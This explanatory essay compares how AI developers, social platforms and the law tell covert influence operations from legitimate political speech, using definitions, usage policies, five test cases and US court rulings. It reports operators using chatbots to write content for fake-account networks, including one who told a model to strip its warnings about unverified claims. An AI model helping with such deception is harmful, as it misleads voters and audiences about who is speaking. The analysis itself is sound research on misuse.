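# Telling covert influence operations from legitimate political speech when AI developers police misuse

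## What is a covert influence operation, and why do AI developers look for them?

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion or politics while hiding who is speaking or on whose behalf. Governments and political operators run them, and some advertising firms sell them as a service. Since 2024, AI developers, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have searched for such operations among their users, banned the accounts involved and published reports on their findings.

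Suppose two people each ask a chatbot for fifty short posts about an electricity tariff, all in the voice of an ordinary customer. One is a volunteer in a campaign for cheaper power, who will send the posts to supporters to publish under their own names. The other controls fifty fake accounts and will publish one post from each. The two requests may match word for word, because the deception starts only after the chatbot has written the posts. If the company bans both users, it silences a campaigner, but if it bans neither, it helps the person running the fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar request, in which a user in Kenya ordered tweets on a power tariff in batches of exactly 50.

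### Why Facebook chose to judge behaviour

AI developers inherited much of their vocabulary from social media platforms, particularly Facebook. On 31 July 2018, Facebook removed eight Pages, 17 profiles and seven Instagram accounts for breaking its ban on "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Gleicher, its head of cybersecurity policy, announced the removals in *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* (2018). The same day, its chief security officer, Alex Stamos, explained in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?* (2018) why the company would not name a culprit. That November, in a post in the series Stamos had started, Gleicher described the offence as people or organisations building networks of accounts to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Facebook's parent company, Meta, still uses the term in its *Inauthentic Behavior* policy.

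By October 2019, Facebook had taken down more than 50 networks in a year. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher explained why the company would act on the behaviour behind these campaigns rather than on the speaker or the message. Most of what the campaigns post is not provably false, and Facebook would accept it as ordinary political talk if real supporters shared it. A rule about content would therefore either miss the campaigns or remove opinions that other people are free to express. The campaigns differ from ordinary political talk in their conduct, because the people behind them hide the organisation responsible, make it look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or evade the platform's enforcement.

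Facebook's later experience supports the point about content. *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2021) describes how the company's investigators saw operators recycle real people's posts to build an audience, and saw real people share memes that operators had made. Matching a text to an operation therefore proves little about the person who posted it.

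The part about behaviour is weaker. Campaigns routinely coordinate their supporters, as CJR notes, citing the communication researcher Shannon McGregor. Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report October 2020* (2020) acknowledges grey areas, such as a local candidate who sets up Pages without disclosing who runs them, or an agency that writes posts that look like the work of individuals. Facebook partly addressed this by requiring fake accounts before it would call something coordinated inauthentic behaviour. That protects a volunteer who organises fifty real supporters, but an internal Facebook document, leaked in 2021, argued that the focus on fake accounts had kept the company from acting against real people who organised before the attack on the US Congress on 6 January. Judging behaviour is probably still the better rule for political speech, but it requires a difficult decision about which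 kinds of coordination are deceptive.

The policy also depended on who was speaking more than its reasoning suggests. Gleicher reserved the broadest measures for operations by foreigners or governments, and promised to announce those removals at once. Domestic campaigns with no government behind them would appear in a periodic report, unless they touched a civic event, threatened imminent harm or involved something new. There are good reasons to treat a state more severely than a local party, but the policy made foreign operations public earlier and more prominently.

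### Actor, behaviour, content

In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then at the network-analysis firm Graphika, gave the field a simple way to analyse a campaign. The paper distinguishes manipulative actors, who knowingly run a covert campaign; deceptive behaviour, the techniques that make a few people look like many; and harmful content, the message itself. American public debate had focused on actors, technology companies on behaviour, and governments on content.

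An influence operation's false content, its coordination and the actor behind it can be discovered at different times, as a 2014 hoax shows. On 11 September that year, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical plant in Louisiana. Officials soon established that there had been no such incident. It became clear only later that the accounts, which had looked like separate frightened residents, were working together. Platforms and the US government took several more years to confirm that the actor was the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company in St Petersburg that ran fake accounts.

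Anyone can read the content, but platforms hold most of the evidence about behaviour and actors. François called enforcement against deceptive behaviour opaque for this reason, and asked how companies would notify people who had joined a deceptive campaign in good faith and whether those people could appeal. François also defended anonymity, arguing that a ban would shut out vulnerable speakers and do little to stop a well-funded intelligence service.

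AI developers now organise their work around this framework too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) argues for studying actors and behaviour alongside content. In one case that supports this, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. A tweet from an account with over 600,000 followers drew more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers drew 57. Six tweets are a small sample, but differences in wording are unlikely to explain such a large gap in views.

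The developer could tell the two users with the tariff posts apart by their behaviour, if it could see that behaviour, or by knowing who they are, but not by the content of the posts.

### Measuring how far an operation spreads

Investigators can rarely tell whether an operation changed anyone's mind, but they can trace where its material went. In *The Breakout Scale*, a Brookings Institution paper, Ben Nimmo (2020) proposed ranking operations by how far their content travels beyond the community where the operators first planted it.

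| Category | How far the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | It stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It reaches several communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without leaving its original community |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
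| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

Nimmo placed a 2017 Polish operation at the bottom of his scale. It used disguised accounts to accuse political protesters of being fake, and produced 15,000 tweets in a few minutes but ended within a couple of hours. An Iranian operation known as Endless Mayfly reached Category Four when Reuters briefly reported a false story, planted on a fake website, about Qatar's preparations for the football World Cup. A rating applies only to one moment, and the same operators can move up or down the scale over time.

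Most operations that AI developers have reported rank low on the scale. None of the five in OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) ranked above Category Two. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) put a fake think tank at the lower end of Category Three. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that in October 2026 OpenAI gave its first Category Five rating, to a Russian operation in Latin America.

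The scale measures only spread. Nimmo meant it to work for any actor, including governments speaking openly, so a high rating is not evidence of deceit. An honest petition that changed a law would belong in Category Six. A low rating can also mislead, because some operators want to befriend a few hundred people or settle into a community, and don't need a viral post to do so. Anthropic called for additional measures for these reasons in 2025, and the 2026 paper *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* responds to this call.

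### What AI developers do

OpenAI published its first report on influence operations on 30 May 2024. It described two operations from Russia, one from China, one from Iran and one by a commercial company in Israel. The operators had used the models for fairly routine work: writing comments and articles, inventing names and biographies for accounts, translating, and fixing code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) described a business that ran more than a hundred fake accounts for paying clients. The report is dated March 2025, but the AI Incident Database gives its publication date as 23 April.

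AI developers can help because they may see an operation earlier than platforms do, while its staff are planning the campaign, choosing targets and drafting material. A platform usually detects an operation once its posts are circulating. Anthropic says its earlier view often lets it step in before an operation finds an audience. It also acknowledges that it cannot see what happens after the operation goes live, which is when the behaviour that Facebook's rule relied on begins.

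The work usually runs in this order:

1. The developer finds a lead. Automated classifiers flag suspicious requests, or an outsider sends a tip. The investigative project All Eyes on Wagner pointed Anthropic to a Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI supplied the lead in the Kenyan case.
2. Investigators examine the account's activity, search the open internet for posts that match the model's output, and look for anything that ties the user to an organisation.
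3. The developer bans the accounts, and sometimes the organisation behind them.
4. It publishes a threat report, which says who ran the operation if the investigators think they know.
5. It gives other companies "indicators", such as web domains and account names, so that they can search their own services.
6. In some cases it refers the matter to public authorities. Anthropic does so "where appropriate", a phrase that leaves the test to Anthropic. OpenAI said it had shared information with authorities on both operations it exposed in October 2026.

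Facebook had worked out most of this by 2018, along with some cautions that still apply. Stamos listed four kinds of evidence about who is behind a network: its apparent political motives, signs of coordination with known groups, its methods, and technical traces. Stamos thought a company should not make public judgements based on political motives, because it lacks an intelligence agency's sources. In the July 2018 case, Stamos declined to blame the Internet Research Agency even though a known agency account had administered one of the Pages, partly because genuine political groups had interacted with the agency's material before.

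Facebook still removed that network and passed its technical findings to US law enforcement. A company can enforce its rules without knowing who broke them, and AI developers do the same. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency and banned the account without establishing which customers had paid for the articles. Chad Greene, Facebook's director of security, wrote alongside Stamos that his team often had to act before it had finished investigating, for instance because someone's safety was at immediate risk or a world event was approaching. A mistaken ban does a campaigner the most damage when that event is an election.

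### The worries on each side

One worry is that developers will also catch legitimate speakers. Activists, diaspora groups, journalists and hired campaign staff write in bulk, repeat agreed messages, and sometimes conceal their names for good reason. Some of them may be working for an operation without knowing it. Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operators in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* controlled a research centre whose Latin American employees did their research in good faith. An investigator who saw only the employees' requests would have little to distinguish them from other researchers.

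The other worry is that developers report operations by adversaries of the United States but miss or leave out similar work by Americans, allied governments or domestic campaigns. OpenAI gave some cause for this worry in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), where it described its task as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", although its definition of an influence operation would also cover a democracy's covert campaign. However, OpenAI's first report included an Israeli company. Developers also publish only a selection of cases. Anthropic says it chose its examples because they were notable and novel, so a country's absence from the reports does not mean that nobody there had an account banned.

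But real operations do harm people. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to polish status reports on a programme against dissidents, which involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. According to the user, operators had spread a false obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, an activist who was still alive. OpenAI found an X account that had posted such an obituary in August 2023, the same month that the Chinese service of Voice of America, the US state broadcaster, reported that the rumour was spreading. Operations also target voters. Anthropic banned a Turkish-linked business that ran about a thousand fake accounts and had loaded millions of Malaysian voter records into a system covering all 222 parliamentary constituencies.

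The same user claimed that operators in the Chinese programme had also used X's complaints system against another critic, Hui Bo, by provoking Hui into arguments and then filing thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone sent the complaints, but by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account.

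## What do the definitions forbid, and what lawful campaigning falls inside them?

OpenAI and Anthropic define influence operations in their threat reports, which explains what their investigators were looking for. But they ban accounts for breaking their usage policies, which set the rules for customers and forbid much more than the definitions cover. For example, a volunteer who uses ChatGPT to write thousands of signed campaign emails is not running a covert operation under either company's definition, but OpenAI's usage policy still forbids it.

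### Five definitions compared

The table compares the two developers' definitions with three others. Meta's comes from its current policy for Facebook and Instagram. Google's comes from a January 2025 report by its threat analysts on misuse of Gemini, its AI model. The third defines "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI), a term that the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, uses in its monitoring. Developers have used the term too, although it is not a company rule. Anthropic, for example, applied it to the Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic.

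| Source | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Covert influence operation | Deceptive attempts to sway opinion or political outcomes by actors who do not reveal their "true identity or intentions" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Influence operation | Efforts to manipulate the information environment, with intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people, "typically while concealing" origin, sponsorship or coordination |
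| Meta, current policy | Coordinated inauthentic behaviour | Sophisticated deception through a network under common control, with false identities at its centre and "adversarial methods" to avoid detection or look authentic |
| Google, January 2025 | Information operation | Deceptive and coordinated attempts to influence online audiences |
| EU diplomatic service | FIMI | A mostly legal pattern of behaviour that harms, or could harm, values, procedures and political processes; it is manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actor may be a state, a non-state group or a proxy |

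These definitions share a vocabulary but differ in what an investigator would have to show.

| Element | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden identity | Optional: hidden intentions also count | Optional | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Hidden principal | Optional | Optional | Optional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Coordination | Not mentioned | Optional | Required, but one person can control the whole network | Required | Required |
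| Intent to deceive | Required | Optional: intent to distort is enough | Required, unless the aim is to evade enforcement | Required | Optional: manipulation is enough |
| Political subject | Required, loosely | Optional | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, loosely |
| Foreign origin | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only for the label "foreign interference" | Not mentioned | Required |
| Harm | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required, but potential harm is enough |

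No single element is required by all five definitions. Only the EU's definition includes harm, so a campaign can meet the companies' definitions without being harmful. Foreign origin matters less than the public discussion suggests, because all four companies' definitions would cover a domestic operation. The definitions therefore would not explain a small number of American cases in the companies' reports.

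An earlier version of Meta's definition limited coordinated inauthentic behaviour to operators who "primarily seek to manipulate public debate", and it also banned deception about how popular something was. Meta has since dropped both passages, along with a separate category for operations by governments. The current text therefore covers commercial fraud as well as political fraud. It still requires that false identities be central to the operation, which is the most demanding requirement in the table.

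### "Typically" and "or"

Anthropic's definition is the widest of the five. It covers efforts to manipulate political discourse with intent to deceive, distort *or* covertly influence, so intent to distort is enough by itself. The operator only "typically" conceals the origin, sponsorship or coordination, so concealment is not required. Read literally, the definition covers a party that issues a slanted leaflet under its own logo.

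I doubt that this is what Anthropic wants to police, and its own cases suggest why it chose the looser wording.

In one of them, Anthropic removed four accounts that supplied material to Russian state media. One belonged to an employee who wrote tickers and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. Viewers of an openly state-owned channel can easily find out who is speaking, so a definition that required a hidden speaker might have missed that work. Anthropic also saw an operator linked to Russian state media tell Claude to remove its warnings that some claims were unverified. The word "distort" describes that conduct well, but it also describes much ordinary campaigning.

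Five months earlier, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) had described influence operations more narrowly, as coordinated efforts that rely on fake personas, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. The party with the slanted leaflet would fall outside that wording unless it had made something up. The April text explained what Anthropic tests its models against, and the same tests counted requests for campaign content as legitimate.

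The phrase "identity or intentions" causes a problem in OpenAI's definition, because most persuasion hides an intention of some kind. A charity may write about one sick child because it wants a change in the law, and a candidate may praise a town's football club because the vote there is close. Both speak under their own names, so a definition that required a hidden identity would not cover them. OpenAI's definition excludes them only through the word "deceptive".

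The August 2026 case that accompanied this definition would have met it without the words "or intentions". The operators were very likely in Russia, reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks and told it to remove linguistic clues to their nationality, so they had plainly hidden their identity. OpenAI still could not establish how they were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the same fake think tank. If OpenAI dropped "or intentions", it would probably miss few genuine cases.

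### What the usage policies say about campaigning

Anthropic's rules on politics have become more permissive. In June 2024 Anthropic banned users from promoting any candidate, party, issue or position, and from lobbying officials. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) ended this ban from 15 September 2025, after users complained that it obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing. The company still prohibited deception and the targeting of individual voters. Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the latest version, which took effect on 12 November 2026, no longer contains the rule against personalised vote targeting.

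The same version gathers the rules on covert campaigns into one section. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explained that these rules already existed but sat in separate sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers may not:

- use fake personas, accounts or organisations to mislead people about who is speaking, how many people hold a view, or whether they are talking to a human;
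- conceal who sponsors a message that aims to influence the public, officials or other decision-makers;
- spread content through fake or "ostensibly independent" outlets or accounts to hide its common source;
- build or sell tools for deceptive campaigns.

The rule on sponsorship is the broadest, and a good deal of lawful public relations work would break it. It applies to commercial as well as political messages, whatever their scale, even if they involve no fake accounts or false statements.

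The disinformation section of Anthropic's policy, which also bans fake personas, makes an exception for "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but not for people who write under an invented name for safety. Elsewhere, the policy forbids customers to unmask pseudonymous people in order to harass, intimidate or surveil them. Anthropic evidently recognizes that some speakers need to hide their identities, and it could easily close this gap by adding them to the exception.

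A broad rule matters more if the company needs little evidence to enforce it. Anthropic's previous policy allowed it to suspend or terminate access if it learned of a violation. Rijo pointed out that the company may now act on suspicion, although it has also added warnings and limits as milder responses. The change is understandable because Anthropic sees little of what happens to a text after it leaves Claude, but it gives campaigners less protection if the company misreads ambiguous conduct.

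OpenAI has kept a broad restriction on political uses. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit political campaigning, lobbying, foreign or domestic election interference, and efforts to discourage participation. A help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, defines "campaigning" as producing or distributing messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The rule applies to every user and covers emails, texts, posts and comments. It also covers messages tailored to a person or group, even if a human checks each one before sending it.

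OpenAI still lets campaigns use ChatGPT for research, internal memos, data analysis, slogans and speeches that a person will deliver. It says the limits are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason applies to honest campaigning as well as covert campaigning, and the rule prohibits some of both. It bans ordinary campaign emails as well as fake testimonials and "other astroturfed activity". A ban under this rule is therefore not evidence that the user deceived anyone.

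Anthropic would allow the volunteer's fifty posts about an electricity tariff unless the campaign was hiding something. Unless the tariff was on the ballot, OpenAI's campaign rule would not apply, because a tariff is not a candidate or a party. OpenAI's ban on lobbying might still apply, but the help page does not define lobbying. OpenAI would forbid fifty posts for a candidate, however open the volunteer was. Its rule is cruder than Anthropic's, but campaigners can tell in advance that mass messaging for a candidate breaks it.

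### Five test cases

Each of the following is a common form of campaigning that is lawful in many countries, although disclosure laws vary.

- **Diaspora group.** An exile association writes posts about repression at home, and its members publish them under their own names.
- **Dissident.** One person runs two accounts under different invented names. Readers do not know that the accounts belong to the same person.
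- **Paid texters.** A candidate's campaign pays supporters to text their friends, and the supporters do not mention the money.
- **Funded citizens' group.** A company secretly pays for a residents' group whose members sincerely agree with it.
- **Ghost-written article.** A public relations firm drafts an opinion article, which its client's chief executive approves and signs.

The verdicts below follow the wording of each text. An investigator might well be more lenient.

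| Case | OpenAI definition | Anthropic definition | Meta | Google | EU | OpenAI usage policy | Anthropic usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diaspora group | No | Arguable | No | No | Arguable | Yes, if about a candidate, party or ballot measure | Arguable |
| Dissident | Arguable | Arguable | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Arguable | Yes |
| Paid texters | Arguable | Likely | No | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes |
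| Funded citizens' group | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Arguable | Only if the company is foreign | Likely | Yes |
| Ghost-written article | No | Unlikely | No | No | No | Only if it counts as lobbying | Unlikely |

The diaspora group's members are real and use their real names, which is enough to clear them under Meta's rule. They might still break Anthropic's ban on using "ostensibly independent" accounts to hide a common source. Publishing the template on the association's website would hide nothing, but if the association circulates it privately because members have relatives at home, an investigator would see near-identical posts and an effort to conceal their source. The EU definition might also cover the group, which is coordinated and may be acting across a border. That depends entirely on whether a shared template is "manipulative".

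The dissident fares badly under these definitions despite having a good reason to hide. An invented name conceals an identity, which is one of the two elements in OpenAI's definition, and Anthropic's policy bans personas that mislead people about origin. Meta's definition requires "particularly sophisticated" deception. Two accounts would hardly qualify, though they might still break Meta's broader rule on inauthentic behaviour. US constitutional law protects much anonymous speech from restriction by governments, but not by companies. A better test would be whether the accounts pretend to be independent of each other. If the dissident used one account to praise the other while posing as a stranger, readers would be misled about how many people held the view, as well as about the dissident's name.

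If the paid texters began each text by saying that the campaign was paying them, Anthropic would no longer object, because the sponsorship would be open. OpenAI would still object, because its rule concerns the mass production of campaign texts. Meta's definition would not apply with or without the disclosure, since the senders are who they claim to be.

The funded citizens' group comes closest to the traditional meaning of astroturfing, and most of the texts cover it or nearly do. Meta's policy is the exception. An older version told users not to mislead people about who owned or controlled a Page, which might have covered the company. The current version mentions deception about the entity that people represent, but only through "inauthentic" accounts, Pages or groups, and a sincere residents' group probably would not count as inauthentic.

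Readers of the ghost-written article are mistaken about who drafted it but not about whose opinion it is. The answer would change if the firm found a professor to sign the article and did not disclose the client. Even if the professor believed every word, the article would conceal its sponsor, which Anthropic's policy forbids and OpenAI's definition would probably cover.

### Objections to "coordinated" and "inauthentic"

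Scholars criticized this vocabulary well before AI developers adopted it. In a 2020 article for Slate, excerpted in the Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?*, the legal scholar evelyn douek argued that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree". Almost everyone who posts online is trying to attract attention, and many do it with help. A company that decides how much help is too much makes a value judgement, and douek expected all kinds of actors to exploit the ambiguity.

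In June 2020 TikTok users, many of them teenagers, signed up as a prank for tickets to Donald Trump's rally in Tulsa, Oklahoma, with no intention of going. Many commentators were delighted, but douek asked how people would have reacted if followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory had done the same to a Biden rally, or if young Russians or Chinese had signed up for protests against lockdowns. Facebook's head of security replied that the prank would not have met the company's definition, because the teenagers had not used fake accounts or coordinated to mislead the platform's users.

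This answer would be the same if the participants were QAnon followers, which rebuts the charge that the verdict depends on whether one likes them. But the rule ignores a real deception, since the teenagers set out to mislead the Trump campaign about the size of its crowd. A platform can reasonably decide that protecting a campaign's ticketing is not its job. Anthropic's definition is broader, and its wording would probably cover the prank as a coordinated effort to deceive people in political life.

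A harder case came in September 2020, when The Washington Post reported that Turning Point Action, an affiliate of the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, had organised a large coordinated posting effort. In *Conservative group used a bunch of teens to evade Twitter and Facebook*, Lopatto described it as hiring teenagers in Arizona to behave like bots. *What Even Is 'Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior' on Platforms?* (McGregor, 2020) reported that most of the messages cast doubt on the electoral process or played down Covid-19 in comments and replies to news posts. Turning Point Action maintained that the posters were real people expressing sincere beliefs, but Twitter and Facebook still suspended or removed accounts.

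The teenagers resembled both the diaspora group and the paid texters, in that they were real people using a common script with money behind it. Facebook did not have to decide whether that alone was deceptive, because it found that fake accounts had also played a part. In October 2020 it traced the network to Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for Turning Point Action, and banned the firm. Gleicher had announced Facebook's policy, in place since 2019, of removing the authentic accounts directly involved in such a campaign along with the fake ones. A sincere teenager could therefore lose an account because of other people's fake ones. Meta's current policy is more lenient toward bystanders, since it allows the company to remove the people responsible and leave uninvolved communities in place.

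In September 2021, Robertson reported in *Facebook will treat coordinated rule breakers using real accounts like troll farms* that Facebook would also act against groups of genuine accounts that worked together to break its other rules, using methods similar to those it used on fake-account networks. This let Facebook act against authentic but harmful groups without calling them inauthentic, while still protecting real supporters who coordinate but break no rule.

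A 2024 survey of work on detecting coordinated behaviour draws a cleaner distinction, treating coordination and inauthenticity as separate properties. The test cases support this, since the diaspora group is coordinated and authentic, while the dissident acts alone and is, strictly speaking, inauthentic. Detectors that look for coordination will therefore pick up many genuine campaigners, which is one source of their errors.

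Thiele and co-authors (2025) would replace inauthenticity with manipulation. This would help the dissident, because it shifts attention from whether the speaker uses a real name to what the campaign does to its audience. But manipulation needs a precise definition before anyone can use it to decide cases. Anthropic and the EU already use the term, and it doesn't resolve the case of the diaspora group's shared template.

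Hurcombe (2025) treats "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" as a label whose meaning depends on who is using it. Meta's policy history partly supports him, since the company has at different times added manipulation of public debate to the definition and removed it.

 The requirement of false identities, however, has survived every revision, so the label has drifted less than the criticism implies.

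### The element that separates the cases best

Coordination is a poor way to tell the test cases apart, because the diaspora association and the secretly funded citizens' group both coordinate. Hidden identity is even worse, because using it as the test would flag the dissident, who has the strongest reason to hide, and miss the company, since the residents in its campaign all use their real names.

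The main difference between these cases is whether the speaker has a hidden principal. The diaspora group and the dissident speak for themselves, and the chief executive signs an article that serves the executive's own company. The paid texters and the citizens' group speak partly for a sponsor their audience cannot see. Most people would want to know who is behind a political message, and the speaker can fix the problem by disclosing the sponsor, without giving up a pseudonym or a shared script.

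A definition that relied only on a hidden principal would be incomplete. Someone who runs fifty fake accounts out of personal conviction has no hidden principal, so a workable rule also needs to cover one person posing as many. A hidden principal is also the element a developer is least likely to find in a chat, because a user who wants fifty posts about a tariff does not need to mention who is paying for them.

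## How far is anonymous, organised or foreign-backed political speech protected?

US courts protect people who hide their own names much more than people who hide a sponsor. That broadly matches the difference between the dissident and the secretly funded citizens' group. But the First Amendment, which protects free speech, limits governments and does not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from banning anyone. The cases are still useful to AI developers because judges have had to work out when secrecy harms an audience and when exposure harms a speaker.

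### Unsigned leaflets and secret members

In *Talley v. California* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people who produced and distributed it. If a "fictitious" club sponsored the handbill, the real names of its managers or agents had to appear too. A court had fined a man named Talley $10 for handing out leaflets that urged a boycott of merchants over racial discrimination in hiring and gave only a group's name, a post office box and a telephone number. Justice Black wrote that persecuted groups had often been able to criticise oppressive laws only anonymously. The city argued that names helped it catch fraud and libel, but the ordinance also covered honest handbills.

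Two years earlier, in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Court had protected the anonymity of an organisation's members. Alabama was trying to expel the NAACP, the civil rights association, and a state court ordered it to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP named its officers but not its ordinary members, and the state court fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court overturned the fine because the association had shown that exposed members had lost jobs and faced threats. Alabama objected that private citizens were responsible for those reprisals, but the justices answered that the reprisals would begin only after the state had forced the names out. They also distinguished ordinary members from paid solicitors and corporate agents, whom a state may have reason to identify.

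The leading case on anonymous campaigning began in 1988, when Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others claimed to express the views of "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 for the unsigned ones. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), seven Supreme Court justices ruled for her. The Court applied "exacting scrutiny", which requires a restriction on political speech to be narrowly tailored to an overriding public interest. Ohio argued that voters needed to know who was speaking, but the Court replied that readers learn very little from a stranger's name. Ohio also wanted to deter lies, but it already had laws against false campaign statements, and nobody had accused McIntyre of lying.

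Justice Stevens quoted an earlier judge's observation that readers can see when a text is anonymous and take that into account. This is a good reason to protect an unsigned leaflet but not a fake persona, because someone who reads a complaint from an invented pensioner can't tell that the real author is hidden. Ohio separately prohibited campaigners from falsely identifying the source of a statement, and the Court left that rule in place.

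McIntyre issued her leaflets in the name of a group, though she had acted almost alone. The trial judge found that she had not misled the public, but Anthropic's ban on using fake organisations to mislead people about how many hold a view could, read literally, cover the leaflets in the leading American case on anonymous speech.

The ruling also left room for narrower disclosure rules. The Court distinguished *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), which had upheld mandatory reports of election spending, because those reports help prevent corruption and reveal less about a person's thoughts than a signature on a leaflet. Justice Ginsburg added that a state might require disclosure in "other, larger circumstances".

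### Foreign propaganda and foreign money

Under a 1962 law, the US Post Office held unsealed mail from designated foreign countries if officials judged it to be "communist political propaganda". The addressee received a card and had 20 days to request the item before the Post Office destroyed it. Corliss Lamont, who published pamphlets, sued over a copy of the *Peking Review*. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because people would be afraid to ask the government for propaganda, especially teachers without tenure and people who needed a security clearance. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case describes it as the first to recognise a right to receive speech.

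The right recognised in *Lamont* belonged to American readers. Justice Brennan left open whether a foreign government had any right to send the material, and in 2020 the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. An exile group in a third country therefore gets little help from these cases. *Lamont* also doesn't help a state that publishes under the names of invented Americans, because the case involved the *Peking Review*, which nobody had disguised. It does count against suppressing an opinion merely because it is foreign.

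Foreign spending on elections gets less protection. Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to give money to three candidates and print flyers supporting Barack Obama. Federal law prohibited both. In *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission* (2011), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the ban. It reasoned that a country may reserve self-government for members of its political community, and that if it can stop foreigners from voting, it can also stop them from spending money to sway voters. The FEC, which enforces the ban, records that the Supreme Court affirmed the ruling in January 2012 without hearing full argument. In *Supreme Court Upholds Ban on Campaign Contributions and Independent Expenditures*, Tara Malloy of the Campaign Legal Center welcomed the result but saw a "serious doctrinal inconsistency" with *Citizens United*,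 the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend on elections.

The ban has little to do with deception. Bluman would have broken it even if he had signed every flyer. But a foreigner who secretly paid for posts about an electricity tariff would not break it, because the judges read the law as allowing foreigners to pay for speech about issues. They also warned that their ruling did not support a ban on issue advocacy or lobbying by foreigners. A developer that finds foreign money behind a political message therefore may not have found anything illegal.

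### Laws that require disclosure

The main American disclosure law for foreign influence is the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) of 1938. People who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal must register with the Justice Department, report their activities and label the material they distribute, but they can still say what they like. According to the Justice Department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the law is meant to let the government and the public judge information knowing its source.

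Under FARA, a foreign principal can be a charity or a private person abroad as well as a government, and acting at its "request" may be enough to make someone its agent, according to ICNL (2026), a centre for the law on non-profit groups. Trying to influence the American public about US policy counts as political activity. If members of a diaspora group in Chicago post about US policy at the request of their association's office in Berlin, they might have to register even though no government is involved. An exemption covers work that does not predominantly serve a foreign interest, but the group would have to prove that it qualified.

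Vague disclosure laws also give prosecutors wide discretion. The Justice Department used FARA against Nazi propaganda during the Second World War and later prosecuted the civil rights activist W.E.B. Du Bois under it. In February 2025 the attorney general limited criminal cases to conduct resembling espionage, but that September a presidential memorandum told investigators to look for FARA violations by non-governmental organisations with foreign ties. Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach* describes a parallel effort to narrow FARA's exemptions. The rules may loosen again. Covington's *DOJ Signals It Will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the department plans to widen the exemptions that companies and law firms use, though it has set no date.

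Rules on political advertising apply to citizens as well. US federal law requires many paid messages about candidates to name the payer, and the Supreme Court upheld such requirements in *Citizens United*. Justice Scalia, dissenting in *McIntyre*, pointed out that Australia, Canada and England also restricted anonymous campaigning.

The United Kingdom's National Security Act 2023 created both a register and a criminal offence of foreign interference. The register, which opened in July 2025, generally covers political work directed by foreign powers, with stricter rules for states that ministers list. The offence can involve misrepresenting one's identity or purpose. It is closer than FARA to what developers mean by a covert influence operation, because it requires deception or coercion as well as a link to a foreign power.

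| Law | What it reaches | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| FARA | Political and publicity work in the United States for a foreign principal | Work with no foreign principal; exempt activities |
| US ban on foreign election spending | Donations by foreign nationals, and their spending for or against candidates | Issue advocacy; spending by permanent residents |
| US rules on candidate advertising | Many paid messages about candidates | Unpaid posts by individuals; most advertising about issues |
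| UK register, general rules | Lobbying, public messages and payments directed by a foreign power to influence UK politics | Public messages that make the foreign power's role reasonably clear; private foreign sponsors |
| UK foreign interference offence | Deception or coercion linked to a foreign power and aimed at elections, public decisions or people's rights | Open advocacy; deception with no link to a foreign power |

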